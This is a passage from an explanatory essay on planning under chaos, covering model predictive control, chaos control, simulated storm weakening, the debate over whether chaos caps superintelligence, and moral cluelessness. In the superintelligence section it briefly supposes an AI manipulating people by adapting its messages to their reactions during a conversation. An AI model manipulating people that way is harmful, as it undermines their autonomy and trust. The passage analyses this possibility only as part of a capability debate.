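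They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, under which a program only has to match the best one when it runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. They construct programs that meet this standard whatever the deadline. For example, an agent that doesn't know its deadline can plan for one second, then start again and plan for two, then four, and so on. If the deadline comes after the first second, the last plan it completed used at least a quarter of the total time.

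An agent can also do much of its computation in advance. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems by how well they perform with different amounts of work and by how much earlier work they can reuse. A neural network trained on the move values from a chess engine's search can play strongly without searching during the game. A planner can also use stored values at the end of a sparse-sampling tree. If these values let the planner look 5 steps ahead instead of 10, with 2 actions and 10 samples of each action at every step, the final level of the tree shrinks from about 10¹³ transitions to 3.2 million.

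## Acting, observing and correcting

An agent that can look only a few steps ahead may still do well over a long period if it can observe what happens and act again, because it then has to predict only as far as its next correction. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts farmers, who can't change their crops if the weather turns bad a couple of months after planting, with the many other planners who can keep adjusting their decisions as new information arrives. Like the farmers, the buyer of the logistic-map ticket couldn't change the decision after paying.

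Suppose an agent wants to keep a quantity at a target, and any distance from the target doubles at each step. The agent can measure the distance to within 0.001 and push the quantity back by the measured amount, so each correction leaves an error of up to 0.001. If the agent corrects every five steps, the error never grows beyond 0.032, however long the process runs. If it corrects once and then stops, a remaining error of 0.001 passes 1 after ten steps and, if nothing limits it, reaches about a quadrillion by step 60.

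An agent that corrects less often needs better measurements. The table shows the accuracy needed to keep the error below 0.032 for sixty steps.

| Steps between corrections | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | 0.00000003 |
| 60 | 0.00000000000000000003 |

In every case, the agent has to gain about 18 digits of information over the sixty steps. Twelve rough measurements can supply a digit and a half each, but no instrument could supply all 18 at once.

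Later measurements also reveal disturbances that occur after the start, such as thermal noise. If each step adds a random disturbance of up to 0.0001, an agent that corrects every five steps still keeps the error below about 0.035. An agent that committed to a plan at the start couldn't allow for those disturbances, even with a perfect first measurement.

Engineers use a method called model predictive control to plan in this way:

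1. The agent estimates the current state from its latest observations.
2. It simulates several plans over a limited planning horizon.
3. It takes only the first action of the best plan.
4. It observes the result and plans again.

*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) studies this method alongside a single intervention at the start, and describes the method as especially effective for chaotic and uncertain systems such as the weather.

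Observing again also limits the damage from a wrong model. The apprentice with the slightly wrong pond equation made forecasts that failed by week eight. If he counted the fish exactly every week and forecast only the next week, he would never be wrong by more than 0.005.

### How much long-range forecasts are worth

Changing course usually uses resources, and a sudden change often uses more than a gradual one, so a planner has a reason to look further ahead. In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2021) studied how much a planner gains from doing so.

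Millner and Heyen set out the full model in a 2018 draft. In each period, the agent chooses a number, such as a level of production. It loses half the square of the distance between its choice and the best choice for that period, plus α/2 times the square of the change from its previous choice, where α sets the size of the penalty for adjusting. The agent also receives new forecasts every period of the best choice for each future period.

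The agent's best choice is a weighted average of its previous choice and the choices it now expects to be best for the current and later periods. If α is 1 and each period counts 95% as much as the one before, the previous choice gets a weight of 39%, the expected best choice for the current period 39%, the next period's 14%, the one after that 5%, and all later periods together 3%. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, periods ten or more steps ahead together get about 0.1%.

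Millner and Heyen then let the agent divide a fixed total of forecast accuracy among different distances ahead. It would put most of the total into forecasts for one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even when adjustment was very costly. When they ignored that forecasts improve as an event gets closer, the same model often favoured long-range forecasts. Accurate short-range forecasts reduce the value of long-range ones because they let the agent correct earlier mistakes.

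The result depends on the agent being able to adjust, so it doesn't cover the farmers' choice of crop or a decision that nobody can reverse. The model assumes that a mistake of a given size does the same harm in every situation, so it leaves out disasters that would make some warnings far more valuable than others. It also assumes that the agent's choices don't affect its environment. Millner and Heyen therefore think it fits local adaptation to climate change better than global efforts to limit it.

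### Holding a chaotic system near a cycle

An agent that can affect its environment may be able to make it more predictable. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that well-timed small pushes can stabilise many chaotic systems. A passage in *The Control of Dynamical Systems* denies that chaotic systems can generally be made more predictable, arguing that small disturbances lead only to other chaotic motions. It says von Neumann was mistaken to imagine that small pushes in the right places could stabilise every unstable motion.

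A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles. Each is a sequence of states that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. The simplest kind is a single state that repeats, such as 0.75 in the logistic map. The system occasionally comes close to each cycle and then moves away. In the method of Ott and colleagues, the agent chooses a cycle, waits for the system to come near it, and then makes a small adjustment at each step to keep the system there.

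Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, apply the method to the logistic map, rx(1 − x), with an agent that can slightly change the multiplier r. If x is close to a value x* that repeats itself, the agent can bring it back at the next step by changing r by

Δr = r(2x* − 1)(x − x*) / (x*(1 − x*))

For the ticket's map, r is 4 and x* is 0.75, so the agent should change r by 10.7 times the distance between x and 0.75. Suppose x is 0.751. Without a correction, the next value would be 0.748, which is twice as far from 0.75 and on the other side. If the agent raises r to 4.0107 for one step, the next value is 0.74999, and the next correction is about a hundred times smaller.

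If the agent can change r by at most 1%, it has to wait until x is within 0.00375 of 0.75. About one step in 180 is that close, but these steps come in runs of two on average, so the typical wait is about 360 steps. Halving the permitted change doubles the wait. Boccaletti and colleagues explain that an agent can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude if it also uses small pushes to steer the system towards the cycle.

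Holding x at 0.75 wouldn't help the ticket's buyer, because the ticket pays only if x is above 0.75. But the map also has a cycle that alternates between 0.345 and 0.905. Suppose the ticket pays out at step 1,000 and the buyer can measure x and change r by up to 1% at every step. The buyer could wait for a chance to hold x on this cycle, with x at 0.905 on even-numbered steps. With this strategy, the ticket would win about 98% of the time instead of a third, although the buyer couldn't predict at the start when the chance would come.

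The agent doesn't need the system's equations for this. Ott and colleagues show how to estimate, from a record of measurements, where the cycle is, how fast the system moves away from it, and how an adjustment shifts the cycle. The resulting model has to be accurate only near the cycle. They add that chaos can be an advantage, because an agent can switch between very different cycles with only small pushes. In a system that already follows a stable cycle, small pushes change the motion only slightly.

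Noise can push the system away from the cycle. In the example with x held at 0.75, random disturbances of up to 0.003 per step would never do this, but larger ones sometimes would. The agent would then have to wait for x to come close to 0.75 again. Ott and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of a map with two variables. The system stayed near the chosen state for long periods, with occasional bursts of chaos that became rarer when there was less noise.

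Boccaletti and colleagues describe experiments that controlled chaos in lasers, chemical reactions, a rabbit's heart and a metal ribbon in a magnetic field. In 2000, they still considered it an open question how to control patterns that spread over space, as in turbulence.

### Steering simulated weather

Researchers have begun to test similar ideas on simulated weather. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) used one simulation to represent the real world. The controller receives only imperfect observations of this simulation, which limits how far ahead it can predict. They used Lorenz '63, the three-variable system described earlier, whose path loops around two "wings" and switches between them irregularly. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), tiny pushes kept the system on one wing at least 80% of the time.

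*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) found that a controller that looks further ahead can use smaller pushes, because chaos has more time to amplify them. But errors also have more time to grow. If the distance between nearby trajectories doubles at each step, a push of 0.0001 grows to about 0.1 in ten steps, and so does an error of 0.0001 in the agent's estimate of the current state.

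Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, moved from these very simple systems to a detailed weather model with grid points five kilometres apart. They tried to weaken a simulated tropical cyclone by removing water vapour from the air just above the sea. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller took new observations, ran 100 one-hour forecasts, and used them to choose where to remove vapour. The goal was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

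The storm weakened in five of six trials, all except the one in which the controller had to concentrate its intervention most narrowly. In the successful trials with small interventions, the controller removed vapour about 250 kilometres from the centre, which weakened the tall thunderclouds around the eye. Sawada and colleagues estimate that each hour's intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of cooling the ocean had estimated that around 100,000 square kilometres would be needed.

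This is still far from a practical way to weaken storms. Removing that much vapour would require cutting evaporation by roughly 25–50%, in places that change from hour to hour. The controller also had unrealistically good information. It measured wind to within 0.1 metres per second at every second grid point, and its forecasts used the same model that generated the storm, so they had no structural error. Sawada and colleagues didn't estimate how often the method would succeed.

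A controller may also have to deal with changes in the system itself. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) tested a controller based on a type of neural network in an eight-variable model that Lorenz devised, while changing the strength of the force driving the model. Without control, a weaker force turned the chaos into a repeating cycle and a stronger one made the swings much larger. The controller kept the system close to its original pattern in both cases. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) considers a model that changes with the seasons and uses signs of an approaching dangerous regime to decide when to intervene.

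### Speed and continued contact

Correction works only if the agent can measure and respond quickly enough. For systems that move too fast, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* proposes calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due. This gives the agent more time but increases the effect of measurement errors. In the logistic map, each step of delay roughly doubles that effect.

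The agent must also keep observing and correcting the system. If it stops when x is within 0.00001 of 0.75, x will be far from 0.75 after about 15 steps. A planner that can't keep doing this may be able to leave behind something that makes the corrections, as a thermostat does.

Some systems can be kept stable without measuring them. A rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, but it falls when the vibration stops.

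### Does chaos limit what intelligence can achieve?

Heninger used the pinball calculation, which put the limit of prediction at 12 bounces, to argue that chaos also limits skill. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply this argument to a superintelligence, which they define as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics. They argue that it would have little advantage over people at tasks that people already do almost perfectly or that nothing could do well.

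AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to illustrate when greater intelligence helps. Most people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence wouldn't help. Chess leaves plenty of room for improvement, and computers have been better than the best human players since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next move if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers.

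Heninger and Johnson also apply the argument to predicting people. Networks of neurons can behave chaotically, typically with a Lyapunov time of less than a second, so even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. A superintelligence therefore couldn't manipulate someone by testing different messages on an exact simulation of that person.

Heninger and Johnson are more sceptical of a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman conclude that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, and that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Heninger and Johnson think this is unlikely. They note that finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic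 system is itself difficult, and that chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, more than intelligence.

Critics, including the writer Gwern Branwen, accept that the ball's path is unpredictable but deny that this limits a player's score. According to Gwern, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that score points and return it safely, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the board. Heninger describes the same strategy but treats it as evidence of a limit, because players have to avoid what they can't predict. Gwern replies that the 12-bounce limit on prediction is irrelevant to skill, since Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion from a limit of 120.

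Someone who can't predict what will happen can still plan to do consistently well, but Heninger's argument relies on the premise that they can't. The buyer of the original ticket can't predict any single result but makes money over many tickets, and a pinball player needs to predict only the ball's short path from flipper to ramp.

A planner can often choose actions whose results it can predict. If one action starts a chaotic process and another reliably earns the highest possible payoff, the planner can take the second without learning anything about the first. A value-equivalent model could leave out the chaotic process for the same reason.

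Gwern also argues that speed, accurate prediction and force can substitute for one another. For example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds if left alone, but simple control systems can hold it in place because they react quickly.

Another objection is that if planning required predicting chaotic systems, people couldn't plan either, yet they have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica. A defender of the argument could reply that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, leaving little for a superintelligence to discover. But nobody has shown this, and continued scientific progress counts against it.

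Heninger and Johnson concede much of the critics' case. On their page for AI Impacts, they acknowledge that it is hard to prove whether systems with many variables are chaotic, and that people can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant to what they care about, or control which chaotic pattern occurs. Some chaotic systems are therefore not truly unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong claim that human behaviour is unpredictable "clearly false".

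The argument still holds when an agent must commit in advance to a detailed prediction of a chaotic system it can't influence. It applies much less to manipulating people, because a manipulator can watch how someone reacts during a conversation and adjust, without exactly simulating that person's brain.

### When other agents push back

Steering is harder when someone else is correcting the same system towards a different target. Suppose distances double at each step, and a planner pushes the system by 0.0001, which should grow to 0.1 in ten steps. An opponent who measures to within 0.001 will find a deviation of about 0.003 after five steps and can cancel most of it. The opponent doesn't need to be more intelligent than the planner or know what the planner intended.

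An opponent can also make its behaviour unpredictable. Even a superintelligence will win only a third of rock, paper, scissors rounds on average against someone who chooses at random, if both players have to choose at the same moment. A Japanese laboratory built a robot that avoids this limit by watching the opponent's hand through a high-speed camera and forming the winning shape almost immediately. The robot would lose its advantage if both players had to write down their choices in advance.

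## Judging consequences too distant to check

An agent can correct a plan only if it sees the results while it can still act. Some effects of an action spread for centuries, so the agent never finds out how accurate its estimate of them was.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects undermine theories that judge acts by their consequences. His argument starts from the fact that ordinary acts change who is later born. Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then run slightly late for the rest of the day and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a few seconds' delay almost certainly means a different sperm fertilises the egg. The child who is born acts differently from the one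 who would have been born otherwise, and has different descendants.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* present the argument that an act's foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean" compared with the effects nobody can trace. If the value of an act depends on all its consequences, we seem to have no idea whether helping someone was better than walking past.

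The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act probably shrink with time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this because the number of people whose identity depends on the act grows with each generation. She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will nearly cancel out. If many independent effects are each as likely to be good as bad, the size of their total typically grows with the square root of their number.

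### A zero average with an enormous spread

The expected difference between two acts can be small and known even when the actual difference is huge and unknown. Suppose helping an old lady is worth 1 to her, and the delay it causes replaces 10,000 of the people born over the next few centuries with others. Each replacement makes the world better or worse by an amount drawn independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100.

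Suppose helping someone does 1 unit of good directly and has 10,000 independent later effects, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The total of the later effects has a standard deviation of 100 × √10,000 = 10,000, so the chance that helping turns out better overall is about 50.004%. The agent should still help, because the expected difference is 1 + 10,000 × 0 = 1. Nobody could confirm that difference by experiment. Even someone who could rerun history with and without the act would need 100 million pairs of runs to get the standard error down to 1.

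Greaves replies to Lenman that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. The agent should give the two stories equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. A forum post on *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* likewise argues that unforeseeable high stakes don't undermine ordinary expected-value judgements, and that distant consequences would matter even if we couldn't track them.

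The reply fails if the evidence about the two acts is even very slightly asymmetric. If each replacement made the world worse by 0.0001 on average, a millionth of the standard deviation of its effect, the 10,000 replacements would cancel the benefit of helping. The reply therefore works only if the agent has no reason at all to expect the replacements to make the world better or worse on average, or has reasons that balance exactly.

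Chaos can justify ignoring some distant effects. A small nudge to a mixing system has almost no effect on its later averages, so moving your hand may cause or prevent a particular hurricane decades from now but hardly changes the probability of one. Nobody has shown that human history mixes in this way. If history has several lasting regimes, a small act could change the chance of ending up in each.

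Lenman's own objection concerns the principle of indifference, the principle that an agent should give possibilities equal probabilities when it has no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give "red" a probability of one half when the alternatives are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when they are red and nine other named colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks a restricted version must be true, because medical statisticians, for example, usually start from a prior that favours no particular answer. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction in general.

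### Reasons that don't balance

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, the agent has some reason to think one act's indirect effects will be systematically better, some reason to think the other's will be, and no clear way to weigh those reasons against each other.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators can estimate how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, because the survivors have children of their own and parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would do harm and that it would do good. The political effects are also uncertain, since foreign-funded health services might weaken the pressure on governments to provide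 their own.

Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical. An agent with inconclusive arguments on both sides doesn't have to give each side a probability of one half.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is certainly hard to maintain if an imbalance of one part in a million between expected good and bad effects matters. Helping someone across a road delays traffic, and an inventive enough person could find reasons to expect the delay to have slightly good or slightly bad long-run effects.

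### Why a set of probabilities can leave two acts unranked

Suppose a donation for bednets has a direct benefit of 10. The effects of a larger population are worth another 50 if they are good on balance and −50 if they are bad. If the agent gives the good case a probability of p, the expected value of donating is

10 + 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 40

Compared with keeping the money, which counts as 0, donating is better if p is above 0.4.

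Suppose the evidence gives the agent no reason to prefer any value of p between 0.3 and 0.7 over another. Greaves explores the view that the agent should use a set of probability functions, one for each value. Across the set, the expected value of donating runs from −10 to 30. Donating has the higher expected value under some functions and keeping the money has the higher expected value under others, so the set doesn't rank the two acts.

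The acts are unranked, not tied. If they were equally good, a slightly larger benefit from donating would make donating better. But raising the direct benefit from 10 to 15 gives a range of −5 to 35, which leaves the acts unranked.

Greaves compares three rules for deciding what an agent with such a set may do:

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Verdict on donating and on keeping the money |
|---|---|---|
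| Liberal | No alternative is better under every function | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative is better under any function | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely, if it is best under every function; definitely not, if it is best under none | It is indeterminate whether either is permissible |

Of the three, she finds the last the most promising explanation of why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes them look like a choice between two equally good options, which seldom troubles anyone. But none of the three determines which act the agent should choose.

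A cautious agent might compare the acts by their lowest expected values, as it could with a range of probabilities for the logistic-map ticket. Donating might be worth −10 relative to keeping the money, so this agent would keep the money. But these figures are only differences between the acts. If the agent uses donating as the baseline instead, keeping the money is worth between −30 and 10, and the same rule favours donating. To apply the rule properly, the agent would need the expected value of the entire future under each function.

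Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest possible loss compared with the alternative, which requires knowing only the differences between the options. Donating could lose 10 and keeping the money could lose 30, so the agent should donate. If the range for p had been 0.1 to 0.5, donating could lose 30 and keeping the money could lose 10, so the agent should keep the money. The answer therefore depends on the ends of the range, which may be as hard to justify as a single probability.

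### Best guesses and robust choices

An agent could avoid these problems by using a single best guess for p. If that guess is 0.5, donating is worth 10 and the agent should donate. Greaves accepts that this orthodox answer may be correct. Two people with the same evidence might choose 0.38 and 0.42 and so make opposite decisions, but that happens with many ordinary decisions. A best guess also lets the agent calculate the value of further research, for example on how birth rates respond when fewer children die.

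The main objection is that the choice of number is arbitrary. DiGiovanni (2026), in a forum post also titled *Cluelessness*, distinguishes an arbitrary choice from a difficult one. If nothing in the evidence favours 0.42 over 0.38, an agent that donates because it chose 0.42 has no real reason to think donating is better.

A third approach is to look for an act that does acceptably under every function in the set. Suppose another charity has an expected value between 3 and 5 whatever p is. The agent still can't rank this charity against the bednets, but giving to it is better than keeping the money under every function. Even the liberal rule therefore forbids keeping the money, and the agent can reasonably choose the new charity.

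*When Decay Meets Stakes* recommends choosing acts whose effects are robust to errors in the model, and investing in ways to discover and correct mistakes. DiGiovanni mentions saving resources until the situation is clearer. It is hard to show that such an act is robust, because saving money or funding research also has indirect effects, and the agent may have left some of them out of the model.

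An agent could also set aside the effects it is clueless about and base its decision on the rest, which would favour donating because of the direct benefit of 10. DiGiovanni thinks this approach arguably leads to a focus on near-term causes. The approach gives a clear answer, but someone who cares equally about all consequences needs a reason to ignore the ones that may be largest.

Greaves points out that everyday decisions have the same structure. A student choosing a degree, or a government deciding whether to raise taxes, has reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people make such decisions without paralysis. She concludes that either the unease about charity is excessive or her three conditions don't fully explain it.

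### Effects nobody has thought of

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows what might happen and lacks only the probabilities. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness is a more basic problem. An agent fails to think of many possible consequences of its acts, and it describes others too coarsely to value them. For example, "the population grows" covers both wonderful and terrible futures.

The argument has three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding of any act's total consequences is too coarse for this. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the total good gives no reason to prefer any act over another, though other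 considerations, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

DiGiovanni argues that discovering a new effect should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered. If an agent's last few discoveries about a plan were all hidden harms, it has some reason to expect more. On this argument, we can't assume that the unknown effects cancel in expectation just because we don't know which way they point.

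This shows that the unknown effects needn't average zero, but the agent might still be able to estimate their average by extrapolating from its past discoveries. DiGiovanni doubts such an estimate because discoveries are a biased sample. People tend to find the possibilities that interest them, and nobody knows how the rest differ.

Another objection is that the argument would rule out ordinary decisions too, because nobody has a complete list of the consequences of crossing a road. DiGiovanni replies that an agent loses its grounds for a choice only when the ranking of its options depends on how it arbitrarily fills in the missing details. We understand traffic well enough that any sensible way of filling them in gives the same answer when we judge only the local consequences. We understand the mechanisms that affect the total good much less well, and people have repeatedly discovered considerations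 that reversed earlier conclusions about it.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether people's judgements about distant effects are better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts that near-term forecasting gives weak evidence that they are, but thinks it is unclear how to weigh that evidence against the possible biases.

### How far ahead people can forecast

The best direct evidence covers 25 years and comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

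Errors, measured by the Brier score, grew by about 0.002 a year in forecasts about nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year in forecasts about borders. Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else.

Error increases partly because the events become harder to predict, even if forecasters lose no skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, and an event is harder to predict the closer its probability is to one half. Someone who gave every case the correct overall frequency would score 0.048 if 5% of borders changed and 0.177 if 23% did, as happened over 25 years. The nuclear specialists beat this kind of forecast by wide margins at both 10 and 25 years, so their knowledge was still useful at the longer range.

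The study gives limited support to a general claim about long-range forecasting. Only 15 participants counted as nuclear specialists, and 65% of all answers were zero, partly because the scale had no step between 0 and 10%. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly. The specialists' advantage depended on how events turned out. It grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had taken place.

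Older forecasts add little evidence because many are too vague to score, according to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. No set of scored forecasts seems to reach more than a century ahead.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated how quickly forecasts of an intervention's benefits lose accuracy as the time horizon grows. It used data from eight randomised trials in development economics, including trials of cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. For each trial, it used a statistical method to predict later results from earlier ones, between 1 and 20 years ahead. The variance of the errors rose gradually and roughly linearly with the time horizon.

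The analysis then applied the shrinkage formula used against the optimizer's curse, with a prior average of zero and an error variance that grows over time, so the estimate of a benefit gets less weight the further in the future the benefit is. The weight falls to 10% after 561 years according to the published summary, but after 1,600 years according to the introduction to the same report. Both figures are extrapolations from 20 years of data, and allowing the trend to be curved rather than straight gives a very wide range of results.

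With either figure, the weight falls slowly, in proportion to 1 divided by time. A steady benefit forecast to last 10,000 years would count as much as about 320 years of certain benefit with the first figure and about 720 with the second. If the forecast benefit grew more than proportionally with time, the most distant years would still count the most.

### When the effect of an act fades

An effect can also fade because later events undo it. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines what this means for longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very far future. It compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, while research to prevent catastrophes such as pandemics would slightly raise the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years.

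He sets that increase, p, very low. If all human labour for a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, the share of that labour that $1 million buys would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The key parameter is r, the yearly rate of events after that date that make the original difference irrelevant. A later catastrophe might destroy civilisation anyway, or a new civilisation might replace one that had died out. The chance that the difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). If civilisation stays on Earth and produces a constant value v each year, the expected value of the research is approximately

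p × v / r

Tarsney counts the health programme as 1 unit and sets v at 600,000 units, or 6 billion years of healthy life per year. The research is then worth more than the health programme only if r is below 0.000000012, which is about one such event every 83 million years. If civilisation spreads to other stars, its value eventually grows with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. The exponential fading eventually outpaces this growth, so the expected value is finite, unlike that of some unbounded payoffs.

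These thresholds are sensitive to p and v. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and civilisation on Earth became a hundred times as valuable, the first threshold would be 0.006 a year.

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney averages over possible values, and the lowest ones contribute most to the average. If civilisation expands into space, dividing r by ten can multiply the expected value by 10,000. He gives such expansion a probability of one in a thousand and, if it happens, gives the same probability to an r of one in a million or less. Those two assumptions alone make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme.

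Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives this challenge if we simply maximise expected value. But longtermism's advantage may depend on assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and he leaves open whether anyone should act on probabilities that small.

The model also assumes that each possibility has a single probability and that the survival of civilisation is good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) finds that someone sufficiently ignorant of whether the long-term future will be good or bad should rate certain global health charities as more cost-effective than reducing the risk of extinction. The comparison also depends on whether the research raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. If it slightly raises the risk under some reasonable probability functions, for example by spreading dangerous knowledge about pathogens, p is negative under those functions.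 The same enormous future then multiplies the harm, and the two ways of spending the money are again unranked.
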